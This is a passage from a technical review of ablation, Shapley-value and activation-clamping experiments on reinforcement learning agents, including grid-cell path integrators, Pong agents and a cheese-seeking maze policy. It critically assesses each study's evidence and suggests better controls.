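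Banino and colleagues' network formed grids even though its place cell targets had no inhibitory surround. It did so only with dropout or similar regularization, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such heavy noise favours a grid code because that code resists errors well. But the amount of dropout is also the programmer's choice.

These results do not establish whether a network uses its grid units. A unit whose pattern comes from the training target can still guide behaviour, as the substituted goal code did, and a network that solves the task can form grids it does not need. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent path integrators in which position updating appeared to depend on units with striped maps, and the networks could path-integrate without their grid units. A later analysis explained this by showing that the network splits the two-dimensional problem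 into two one-dimensional ones, tracks each with striped units, and builds the grid from the stripes because the training target rewards it. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration.

### Knocking out whole classes of units

Most cells in the brain region that contains grid cells have no tidy firing pattern. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, asked whether these cells matter less for navigation. They compared many networks with recordings from 620 mouse cells. Path integrators trained on place cell targets predicted the recordings best, while a model made almost entirely of grid units predicted the non-grid cells poorly. The share of grid-like units was a weaker guide to how well a network matched the brain, because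 most architectures matched the mice's distribution of grid scores better before training than after.

In the two best networks, Nayebi and colleagues silenced either every unit with a grid score above 0.3 (21 to 24 percent of a layer) or every unit with a border score above 0.5 (16 to 20 percent). For comparison, they silenced equal numbers of heterogeneous units, drawn at random 100 times. No lesion reduced performance by more than about 4 percent. With the loosest definition of a grid unit, losing the grid units hurt one network slightly more than losing heterogeneous units did, and hurt the other network less. With stricter definitions, the two kinds of lesion did similar damage.

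The result is weak evidence against a special role for grid and border units. Silencing a quarter of the layer barely hurt performance, which suggests so much redundancy that this test could miss large differences in what the units contribute, as with h1 in the toy agent. Repeating the comparison with half or three-quarters of the units silenced would be more informative. These networks also learned from supervised targets and never chose an action, so the result doesn't show how a policy would use either kind of unit.

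### An agent that learns its position code from reward

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) studied agents that had no position targets. The agent runs along a track 200 units long and earns a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward by a random amount. It observes its last speed, whether it is in the dark zones at either end, and whether it has just received a reward. On half of the trials, a cue also signals the reward zone. On the rest, the agent can find the zone only by adding up its speed over time.

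The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the analysis focused on one with a recurrent layer of 512 units. This agent still stopped in the right place when its speed was halved or doubled, so it had learned to measure distance rather than just count steps. Individual recurrent units mostly responded to mixtures of location and speed. Among the units with the most weight in the location code, many gradually became more or less active along the track.

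To describe the population, Hawes and Nolan used principal components, the directions in activation space along which the 512 activations vary most. The first two components traced a loop that matched the agent's position closely enough to decode it. To test whether the agent uses this loop, they clamped the components while it ran. If h is the vector of activations, p_i the direction of component i (with length 1), c_i its present value and c_i* the chosen one, the clamp amounts to

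h′ = h + Σ_i (c_i* − c_i) · p_i

and the altered activations feed both the action and the next step of the recurrent layer.

The agent never stopped on the track when the first two components were clamped at values typical of places far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere when they were clamped at values typical of the zone or the stretch just before it. It ignored the cue unless the clamped position was close to the zone. This is what we would expect if the agent reads its position from these two components. However, such a clamp can pair a position with other activity that never accompanies it in normal play. Hawes and Nolan confirmed that the activations stayed within their usual ranges when the sixth component was clamped.

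The agent relies on more than the two leading components. It needed the first 15 to collect more than 99 percent of the rewards, and more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1 percent of the variation in activity and hardly affects the decoding of position, but setting it to zero cut the rewards on trials without a cue by 93 percent.

Hawes and Nolan found the same division in the recurrent weights, which they split into 512 patterns of decreasing strength. The five strongest patterns were enough to earn over 75 percent of the rewards, but earning over 99 percent took at least 224. The many weak patterns corrected errors. When the speed changed abruptly for one step, the location estimate became wrong. The full network corrected it on the next step, but a network reduced to its two strongest patterns did not. Hawes and Nolan found a similar correction in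 an agent that navigated a two-dimensional maze.

They devised a displacement score for single units. They silenced one unit's connections back into the recurrent layer, left its connections to the output intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Any shift therefore comes from the unit's effect on the network's memory, including its running estimate of position, not from the unit's direct effect on the action.

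A unit's tuning poorly predicted its effect on behaviour. Units with similar activity along the track, or similar weights in the leading components, could affect behaviour very differently. Morcos and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch between selectivity and importance in image classifiers.

Hawes and Nolan could nevertheless shift the agent's stopping place predictably by changing fewer than 2 percent of the units, in some tests eight of the 512. They picked units with high displacement scores and either silenced them or multiplied their outputs by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25. When they picked units by their weight in the leading components instead, they needed larger groups. The test is partly circular, because they chose the high-scoring units for their effect on stopping. But they measured that effect one unit at a time and at a constant speed, and it carried over to groups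 of units and to normal, variable speeds.

In the population experiments, clamping the two components inserted the code for another place, and the agent acted as though it were there. In the single-unit experiments, silencing or scaling eight units showed that the agent's estimate depends on them, but didn't give them the values they have elsewhere on the track. Testing whether one of these units signals position would require replacing its activity with a value recorded at another place and checking that the stopping point moves by the amount its tuning predicts. That value would have to come from a run at the same speed, because each unit's activity also varies with speed.

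## Ablating units in Pong and other small agents

Hawes and Nolan's agent spread its estimate of position over hundreds of units, so it was hard to tell what each one contributed. An agent with only a few active units should be easier to understand, because an experimenter can silence each unit alone and in every combination. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports such agents for the video game Pong.

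### Pong agents with a handful of active units

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles until one has 21 points, so the agent's score runs from −21 to +21. Norton's agents use three convolutional layers to turn the last four frames into 3,136 features. These features pass through two 64-unit dense layers, and separate outputs give the policy and the value. Training updated every layer of the fully trained agents but only the later layers of the frozen agents, whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights.

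Norton called a unit in the first dense layer active if its activation averaged more than 0.01 over 1,000 frames. Fully trained Pong agents had 58 to 64 active units, while frozen agents had 1 to 11. A wider layer made little difference, since two frozen agents with 128 units had 5 and 14 active units. Norton tentatively suggests that random features contain only a few directions useful for Pong, while trainable convolutional layers can supply as many useful features as the dense layer has room for.

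The threshold is a crude measure of whether a unit does anything. A unit that always outputs 0.02 counts as active, although it gives later layers no information. A unit that outputs 9 in one frame out of a thousand and 0 in the rest averages 0.009 and counts as inactive, although that frame might decide a point. Norton therefore added two ablation tests, a keep test that silences the inactive units and a remove test that silences the active ones.

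| Pong agent | Active units | Intact score | Inactive units silenced | Active units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 2 | −3.8 | −4.3 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 3 | +15.2 | +14.8 | −21.0 |
| Fully trained | 64 | +19.7 | +19.6 | −21.0 |

The keep test shows that the frozen agents can do without their inactive units, including any that are active only rarely. The remove test is much less informative. All 64 units are active in the fully trained agent, so silencing them removes the whole layer and blocks all information about the screen. Silencing the frozen agents' active units has nearly the same effect, because their other units are already close to zero. Both kinds of agent then stop responding to the ball and lose every point. This confirms that information about the game has to pass through the layer, which the architecture already guarantees. Norton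 could have silenced three randomly chosen units in the fully trained agent to compare how much the two kinds of agent depend on a few units.

Norton also reports that agents come to depend on active units early in training, because removing those units after only 5 million steps gives a score of −21. But two of the three agents tested already scored −21 at that point with every unit intact, so the ablation could not have lowered their scores.

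The agents with one or two active units all had losing average scores, from −0.9 to −11.5. The frozen agents that won had at least three active units.

The remove test can mislead, as results from another game, Freeway, show. The agent guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and walking up in every frame earns about 65 percent of the best score. One frozen agent had four active units, and silencing them only changed its score from 22.0 to 21.9. Norton concludes that a count of active units means little without ablation. In another frozen agent, silencing the five active units cut the score from 20.8 to 0, and Norton considers these units a real bottleneck for information. But the same agent scored 22.4 when Norton instead silenced the active units of the second dense layer, which kept almost all information about the screen from reaching the output. The agent evidently didn't need the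 screen to reach its usual score. Silencing the five units probably made it repeat some action other than walking up, much as silencing the constant unit changed the toy agent's choice.

More active units also don't have to mean more separate signals. Norton measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where the λ's are the variances of a layer's activations along their principal components. If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. In the game Breakout, a fully trained agent had 51 active units in its first dense layer but a ratio of only 3.6 in its second. Six frozen agents had 17 to 25 active units and ratios of about 10 to 17. The fully trained agent's many active units therefore fed a layer whose activations mostly varied together. The contrast depends on the test conditions, though. These figures come from games in which the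 agent's previous action repeated at random a quarter of the time. Without the repeats, the fully trained agent's ratio was 8.9 and the three frozen agents tested averaged 9.5.

### The agent with three active units

One frozen Pong agent scored +19.4 with only units 42, 47 and 54 active. Norton measured how each unit relates to the agent's actions and to the value. The Fisher ratio compares how much a unit's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action.

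| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value | Variance in value explained by a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | 0.077 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | 0.267 |

A small neural network that received all three activations explained 0.993 of the variance in value. This fit was nonlinear and the single-unit fits were linear, so the difference between them does not show that the units carry little information about value separately. Suppose a unit is equally often at 0, 50 and 100, and the value is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. A linear fit explains none of the variance, while a nonlinear fit explains all of it. If Norton's three units varied independently, a linear fit to all of them would explain 0.264 + 0.077 + 0.267 = 0.608 of the variance, and the rise from there to 0.993 would be due to the nonlinear fit. A linear fit to all three units and a nonlinear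 fit to each would show how much of the difference comes from combining them.

The figure of 0.993 is also close to what the architecture guarantees. If value here means the network's own estimate, the later layers compute it almost entirely from these three activations, because the other 61 are near zero. Any sufficiently flexible fit to the three should therefore recover it, whatever the units respond to. A fit to three different mixtures of the units should do equally well, as long as the original activations could be recovered from the mixtures, so the joint fit isn't evidence that each unit has its own meaning.

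Norton's figures for the actions also give little reason to assign one meaning to each unit. The agent effectively uses three actions: up, down and staying still. Norton treated the three activations as coordinates and measured the distance between the average points for each pair of actions. Up and down are 127.3 apart, up and still 107.2, and down and still 20.5. The last two distances add up to 127.7, barely more than the first, so the three points lie almost on a straight line, with "still" between the other two and close to "down". On average, the actions differ mainly along one direction in activation space. Units 42 and 47 both vary considerably along it, so there is no sign that one stands for up and the other for down.

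### Testing the label "value encoder"

Norton calls unit 54 a value encoder because its average activation hardly differs between actions and its correlation with value is the highest of the three units (0.516). The correlation is a weak basis for the label, since unit 42's is almost as high (0.513) and Norton describes that unit as mainly supporting action selection.

Silencing unit 54 cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton explains this by noting that the policy and the value share the same units, so the three must serve both purposes. But in these tests the agent always took the action that the policy rated highest, so if unit 54 affected only the value, silencing it would have left the score unchanged. The 12-point drop therefore shows that it affects the policy.

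A low Fisher ratio is compatible with this, because the ratio compares only averages, one unit at a time. Unit 54 may change how the policy responds to units 42 and 47 without itself favouring any action. It may also supply a fairly steady input that later layers depend on. Holding the unit at its average would help distinguish these cases. If the score stayed near +19.4, the agent would need the unit's level but not its changes. If the score fell, plotting the unit's activity against the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles could show what it tracks. A unit that tracked the ball's direction, for example, might well correlate with value, since some directions are more dangerous than others.

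Unit 54 may still encode value, among other things, but that is not why the agent needs it during play.

### Silencing blocks of units in control agents

Researchers have also silenced parts of dense layers in agents that control physical or simulated machines. In these studies, they silenced units only in blocks.

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that moves a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They trained the agent five times from scratch, divided its second-to-last layer into ten blocks of neighbouring units, and silenced one block at a time. They measured how this changed the robot's sideways movement and rotation for 24 images of the wire. No ablation eliminated an action. Each shifted the output in one direction regardless of the image, and only a few shifts were large.

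They clustered the 50 patterns of change from the five agents to look for common roles. Six clusters fitted best, and each contained blocks from at least four agents. They conclude that the network has localized functions, as the brain does. But the clusters overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of 0.309, where values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters.

Similar clusters could also arise without any localization. Two outputs that can each shift left or right allow only four combinations of direction, so blocks from different agents are bound to resemble one another. The order of units in a dense layer is also arbitrary, since reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. Lillian and colleagues could have repeated the clustering with blocks of randomly chosen units to test whether neighbouring units have anything special in common. If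 silencing a block shifts the output by about the same amount for every image, the block was adding a roughly constant offset, which is poor evidence that it carried information about the wire.

Meyes and colleagues silenced 5 to 90 percent of one layer at a time in their three control agents. The agent that only balanced a pole on a cart generally coped with losing up to half of its first layer, while the two that swung a pole or pendulum up lost performance steadily as the ablations grew. In the second layer, even small ablations severely impaired the two agents with a cart, but the agent without one coped with losing up to a third. Some ablations raised the score.

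From this pattern, they suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. But the three networks were trained separately, and in each one the second layer receives input only through the first. The first layer must therefore carry any information about the cart that the second layer uses, perhaps redundantly enough that the information survives the loss of many units.

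The smallest ablations came closest to testing individual units. In the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, silencing 20 of the first layer's 400 units usually did little harm, but silencing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. The remaining units' correlations with the action strengthened when units 100 to 119 were silenced and weakened when units 270 to 289 were. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the interplay between units matters more than what each does alone. The changed correlations are hard to interpret, though, because they could result simply from the agent meeting different situations when it drops the pole than when it balances it. Running the intact agent's recorded observations through the damaged network would remove that difference.

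### Neurons ranked by success

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for what they call RL skill neurons, whose activation predicts whether the agent succeeds. Their agents learned Atari games and robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. They counted each unit in a dense layer as a neuron, and used the average of a whole channel as the neuron in convolutional layers.

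For each neuron, they computed

Acc = share of steps on which the neuron's activation and the agent's performance are both above their averages, or both not above them

Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

Because the score takes a maximum, a neuron can score highly if its activation is reliably low when the agent succeeds. In the robot tasks, performance is either success or failure. One neuron in an agent trained to open a drawer tended to have higher activation when the agent succeeded. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron encodes a skill needed for the task. It could equally be responding to the sight or position of the open drawer, in which case success would cause the higher activation.

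Like accuracy for rare game events, the score can be high by coincidence. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of steps and an unrelated neuron is above its average on 10 percent, Acc is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the neuron's score is 0.82.

Lan and colleagues tested their selection by protecting the top-scoring fifth of neurons while the agent learned other tasks. They multiplied updates to the weights feeding each protected neuron by 0.2 × (1 − Score), which for a score of 0.9 leaves 2 percent of the usual change. The agent also occasionally relearned from stored experience of earlier tasks. Across three pairs of robot tasks, average success was 0.90, 0.96 and 0.95, compared with 0.78, 0.72 and 0.72 when they protected randomly chosen neurons. For the last pair, relearning from stored experience without protecting any neurons gave 0.70, so protecting random neurons hardly helped.

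This is good evidence that the score finds neurons whose weights help preserve a skill. But protecting neurons changes how they learn without altering their activations, so the test can't show what any neuron signals. As in Lin and colleagues' shuffling experiment, it would also be fairer to compare these neurons with equally active ones.

The name "skill neuron" is also imprecise, because many of these neurons are in the critic, which doesn't choose actions. In all three pairs, protecting neurons only in the critic gave slightly higher average success than protecting them only in the actor. Lan and colleagues suggest this is because the critic guides the actor's learning. As with Norton's unit 54, a neuron's role in learning is a separate question from its role in play.

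### Shapley values for units

Silencing one unit at a time misses redundant units, and silencing a block doesn't divide the damage among its members. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, addressed both problems with the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share out the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine silencing every unit and then switching the units back on one at a time, in random order. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give the definition as

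φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_R [v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R))]

where n is the number of units, R runs over all n! orders, S_i(R) is the set of units that come before unit i in order R, and v(S) is the performance with only the units in S intact.

The toy agent's units h1 and h2 are redundant. With the goal on the right, P(right) is 0.047 with both units silenced, 0.953 with only one active and 0.9999 with both active. Silencing one unit in the intact agent therefore lowers P(right) by only 0.047, which suggests that each unit contributes only that much. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit is switched on first adds 0.905 and the other adds 0.047. Each unit is first in half of the orders, so both get the average, 0.476. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.047 to 0.9999, and the unused copy h3 gets zero.

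However, the same calculation gives 0.476 for each unit in the other version of the agent, which multiplies h1 and h2 and so needs both. A Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish units that can replace each other from units that can't work separately. An interaction term does:

I = v(both) − v(h1 alone) − v(h2 alone) + v(neither)

The interaction term is −0.86 for the redundant pair and +0.95 for the pair that has to work together. Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged a version of this term over ablations of the other parts of their Space Invaders network to find redundant and cooperating connections.

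Calculating exact Shapley values for n units requires testing 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers usually sample orderings of the units instead. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced faster versions of the method and applied them to simulated foraging agents whose networks had up to 100 elements. These agents had evolved through selection and mutation instead of learning from reward during their lifetimes.

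Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, used Shapley values to find out how evolved agents count. To eat, an agent had to stand on food for an exact number of steps. The researchers randomized when a neuron fired but preserved its average rate, so they didn't have to choose a fixed replacement value. This doesn't change a neuron that always fires, so that neuron gets no credit for its constant contribution.

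In an agent that waited seven steps to eat, the researchers calculated Shapley values for the connections between its ten neurons, disrupting the connections only while the agent stood on food. The significant connections led them to neurons 1, 4 and 7, but they had to follow the neurons' activity step by step to see how the agent counts. Neuron 4 excites neuron 7, which builds up charge and fires on the sixth step. This switches neuron 4 off on the seventh, and the agent closes its mouth and eats.

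A high Shapley value can be misleading. Fakhar and Hilgetag's top-ranked neuron, neuron 0, is the output for doing nothing. One of its inputs excites it, and a connection from the neuron back to itself inhibits it. Cutting only that feedback connection lets the neuron dominate the other outputs, so the agent freezes and gets shot. Cutting the exciting input as well restores performance. Neuron 0 has to stay quiet for the agent to perform well, but its rank doesn't show this. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that Shapley values measure how much an element contributes, not what it computes.

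Shapley values also depend heavily on the performance of badly damaged networks. The calculation gives equal weight to every possible number of other active units, so silencing one unit in an otherwise intact network of n units contributes only 1/n of the average, or less than 2 percent for a layer of 64. A unit can get a high value because it would matter if many others were missing, even if it makes little difference in normal play. Reporting the effect of silencing each unit alone alongside its Shapley value would reveal such cases.

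The method now works on much larger networks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks as large as a language model with 56 billion parameters, and calculated contributions to each output separately. In an agent, this would let an experimenter measure a unit's contribution to each action instead of only to the final score.

Norton's Pong agent has only three units, so each unit's contribution can be calculated exactly by testing all eight combinations of active and silenced units. Norton's results cover three of them: the agent scored +19.4 with all three units, +7.4 without unit 54 and −21 with none. Testing the other five would show how much each unit contributes to the 40.4-point difference between the intact and fully silenced agent, and how well units 42 and 47 can play without each other.

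## Steering a maze agent by clamping one activation

Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations in a layer of the maze agent introduced at the start to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the part of the maze that this activation corresponds to. This was a much smaller change than those in earlier work. Banino and colleagues redirected an agent by replacing its whole goal code, and Hawes and Nolan clamped two components of a recurrent layer to redirect theirs.

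### An agent with two destinations

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size, from a single square for the first network to 15 × 15 squares for the last. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, whose region was 5 × 5 squares. It sometimes ignores cheese placed elsewhere and heads for the top right.

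In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) checked whether this agent had merely learned to go up. They built a maze where the way to the corner led left and another path led up, and the agent chose left with 96 percent probability.

Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, and were correct in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the top-right corner and to the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Distance from the decision square mattered both in steps and in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because only the number of steps affects the discounted reward. Since these distances influence the agent's choice,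 any signal of the cheese's location should affect the agent more in some parts of the maze than in others.

### Picking the channels by eye

Mini and colleagues began by running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations in a layer about halfway through. They then subtracted this difference, which they call the cheese vector, from the layer's activations at every step the agent took. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

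A cheese vector taken from one maze often worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that the vector removes the signal that cheese is at a particular location, not a general tendency to seek cheese.

Mini and colleagues next looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the positive patch moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels in this way and found eleven that tracked the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

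Picking channels by eye is a reasonable start, but it leaves unclear which ones belong in the group. It would be easy to miss a channel whose activation dipped at the cheese, or one that tracked the cheese only in one part of the maze. A score would make the selection repeatable. For example, the researchers could have measured how far each channel's peak activation was from the cheese in a few hundred new mazes, then compared the results with those from an untrained network.

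### What resampling shows

In the resampling test described earlier, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places.

It would help to know how often moving the real cheese to the same locations changes the action. The eleven channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence if that figure were also about 40 percent, and about half if it were 80 percent.

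A second version of the test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues resampled the channels at every open square of 30 mazes, not just at the decision square, and measured the average change in the action probabilities. They repeated this with eleven other channels chosen at random, and compared channel 55 with a channel that did not seem to track the cheese.

| Channels resampled | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese location random |
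|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone (not cheese-tracking) | 0.06% | 0.06% |

As predicted, the cheese's location changes the effect of resampling the eleven cheese-tracking channels and makes little difference for the other channels. But 70 percent of the effect of resampling the eleven remains when the cheese is in the same place, and this is still larger than the effect of resampling the others. The eleven must therefore carry something besides the cheese's location.

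Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than they would expect if the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on actions in general, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The second point is persuasive because in most corridors only one direction makes sense wherever the cheese is, so a signal for the cheese's location would change little there. At the decision square, where the location matters most, changes occurred only 28 percent as often with the cheese in the same place as with the cheese elsewhere.

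### One activation at +5.5

Mini and colleagues chose a target square in the maze and found the corresponding position on channel 55's 16 × 16 grid. At every step, they ran the network as usual up to that channel's layer, replaced the value at that position with +5.5, and let the remaining layers compute the action. They left the other 255 values in the channel and the other 127 channels unchanged. The unit tested is therefore one position in a convolutional map, and it corresponds to a place in the maze largely because of the network's architecture.

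The agent went to the target and ignored the real cheese in three of the four main example mazes, but not in the fourth. In some other mazes, the clamp did not change the agent's most probable path.

To measure the effect across whole mazes, they used the normalised path probability. Their mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the path has n moves and the policy gives the i-th of them a probability of p_i, then

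P_path = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along a path, which makes paths of different lengths comparable. For example, if a path has four moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance that the agent walks straight to the target is their product, 0.073. The score is the fourth root of that product, 0.52.

On long paths, the score can differ greatly from the success rate. If an agent gives 19 moves a probability of 0.99 each and the decisive turn a probability of 0.01, it will walk straight to the target less than 1 percent of the time. Its score is 0.79 because the 19 easy moves keep the geometric mean high. An agent that picked among the five actions at random would score 0.2 on every path.

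Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes and computed this score for every open square, clamping the activation that corresponded to each square in turn. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they clamped one activation of channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Scores were lower in larger mazes.

These averages need a baseline, because even an untouched agent gives high probabilities to the moves on its usual route to the top right. Mini and colleagues show the untouched agent's scores as a heatmap but don't report their average, so it is unknown how much of the 0.647 is due to the clamp. For a version that set seven of the channels to +2.3, they plot the ratio of scores with the intervention to scores without it. This ratio was above 1 at every distance from the usual route, so on average the intervention helped at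 all of them.

These scores come from mazes with the cheese removed, so they also don't measure how well the clamp competes with real cheese. The four example mazes do test that, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

### Where steering fails

Steering works best for targets close to the route the agent would take anyway. With the seven-channel version, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on the path to the top right and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that path. The lower score is only slightly above the 0.2 for random choice, but the agent scored even lower without steering.

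Alex Turner, who supervised the project, informally estimated that changing about eleven activations would send the agent to the top left of the largest mazes 50 percent of the time and to the bottom right 14 percent of the time. Mini and colleagues had not measured these rates.

Real cheese also attracts the agent less when it lies far from the top-right corner, so a clamp that convincingly imitated cheese should fail in many of the same places. The clamp's uneven success is therefore weak evidence against reading the activation as "cheese here". A better test compares the clamp with real cheese at the same square. When Mini and colleagues placed real cheese on each square in turn, the agent's scores were higher than with either kind of clamp. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

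The other 117 channels probably account for some of the gap between the clamp's scores and those with real cheese, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the clamp only roughly copies cheese's effect on the eleven channels. It sets one position in each channel to the same value, while real cheese may activate several neighbouring positions and affect each channel differently. Resampling the eleven channels from a run with real cheese on the target square would remove this difference. If the scores were still lower than with real cheese, the remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

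The eleven "cheese-tracking" channels have similar maps, but clamping different ones did not always have the same effect on the agent. Channel 88 steered the agent much as channel 55 did, while the influence of channel 42 seemed confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. Mini and colleagues suspect that later layers use each channel to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

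### Silencing the same channel does little

Before trying the clamp, Mini and colleagues set all of channel 55 to zero and compared the agent's movements in dozens of mazes. This reliably weakened cheese-seeking, but only slightly, and they saw no other change in behaviour. They judged this by eye and give no numbers.

Channel 55 would seem a minor part of the network from this ablation alone. But ten other channels still track the cheese when channel 55 is ablated, and this redundancy explains some of the contrast, as it did for the toy agent's unit h1.

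The two interventions also differ in size. Channel 55 is normally around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere, so zeroing it lowers the peak by 0.6, while the clamp raises the target position by 5.7, more than nine times as much. One would expect the larger change to have the larger effect even without redundancy. Zeroing all eleven channels together and clamping channel 55 to 0.6 at a new position would separate these explanations.

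### Is +5.5 a value the network ever uses?

The hand-tuned clamp is therefore far outside the normal range for cheese. Mini and colleagues chose such a high value because it worked better than natural ones. The result shows that the later layers can turn a strong signal at one position of channel 55 into movement towards the matching place in the maze, but not that the natural signal of 0.6 has the same effect on its own.

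The clamp may need such a large value because the agent normally relies on several channels at once. With real cheese in the maze, a clamp on channel 55 has to outweigh ten other channels that still mark the cheese's true location. But the clamp would also need a large value if channel 55 normally had little influence. In that case, +5.5 would be large enough to have an effect even through a weak connection, as an extreme value did for the idle unit h4 in the toy agent.

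Three other results make this second explanation less likely. Resampling channel 55 alone inserts only natural values, and it changed action probabilities more on average when the cheese's location was random (0.31 percent) than when it was the same (0.18 percent). Clamping all eleven channels to +1.0, less than twice channel 55's usual peak, steered the agent slightly better than clamping one channel to +5.5. Mini and colleagues also replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial map that was −0.2 everywhere except for a high value at the target. The agent was about as easy to steer as before and slightly less attracted to the real cheese, which suggests that the positive peak matters much more than the pattern of negative values.

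Clamping channels that don't track the cheese would be a useful control and could strengthen the case. Mini and colleagues compared the cheese-tracking channels with randomly chosen ones when they resampled, but their heatmaps don't include this control. Since every channel in the layer is a map of the maze, many of them might each attract the agent to a location when given a large positive value there. If setting channel 52 to +5.5 had the same effect, the clamp would reveal more about convolutional networks in general than about channel 55.

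### A goal, or the location of the cheese

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" and the clamp as a way to retarget its goal. In the online discussion, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as motivation when it could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that the term was shorthand for any part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place in the maze, which is the cheese's location when cheese is present. Under this definition, changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation.

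The reader objected that if a more capable agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs will not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, whereas changing its values might. Turner agreed that this kind of retargeting would probably not be practical for a highly capable system, and said that the main aim was to understand how training shapes motivation.

The evidence suggests that channel 55 represents the cheese's location rather than the agent's current goal. It marks the cheese even in places where the agent tends to ignore it, which a unit for the current goal should not do. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven channels with activations from mazes where the cheese was far from the top right, the agent often went to the top right instead, as it does with real cheese in such places. Whether the agent pursues the cheese therefore seems to depend on how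 later layers combine these channels with other information about the maze.

Adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it should roughly double the layer's response to the cheese, but it did not make the agent any more likely to seek the cheese. If the strength of the signal measured how much the agent wanted cheese, doubling it should have had some effect, at least in mazes where the agent was undecided. This also suggests that the signal represents the cheese's location, since a location signal could already be clear enough for later layers to use.

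Researchers could test this further without intervening by comparing channel 55's peak activation in runs where the agent reached the cheese and runs where it went to the corner, matched for the cheese's position. Equal peaks would support the interpretation that the channel tracks the cheese's location, while lower peaks in the corner runs would suggest that it also reflects the agent's choice.

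### Later work on the same network

A 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the network's choice of action. It compared pairs of mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded strongly when the route led up. When the cheese was in the region where it appeared during training, a total activation above 30 in this channel meant that the route almost certainly led up.

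When the cheese was elsewhere, the same high activation often pointed to the top-right corner. At decision squares where the total exceeded 30, the agent still went up about 95 percent of the time but usually missed the cheese. "Go up" therefore describes the channel better than "the cheese is up", although the two were hard to tell apart in the training mazes.

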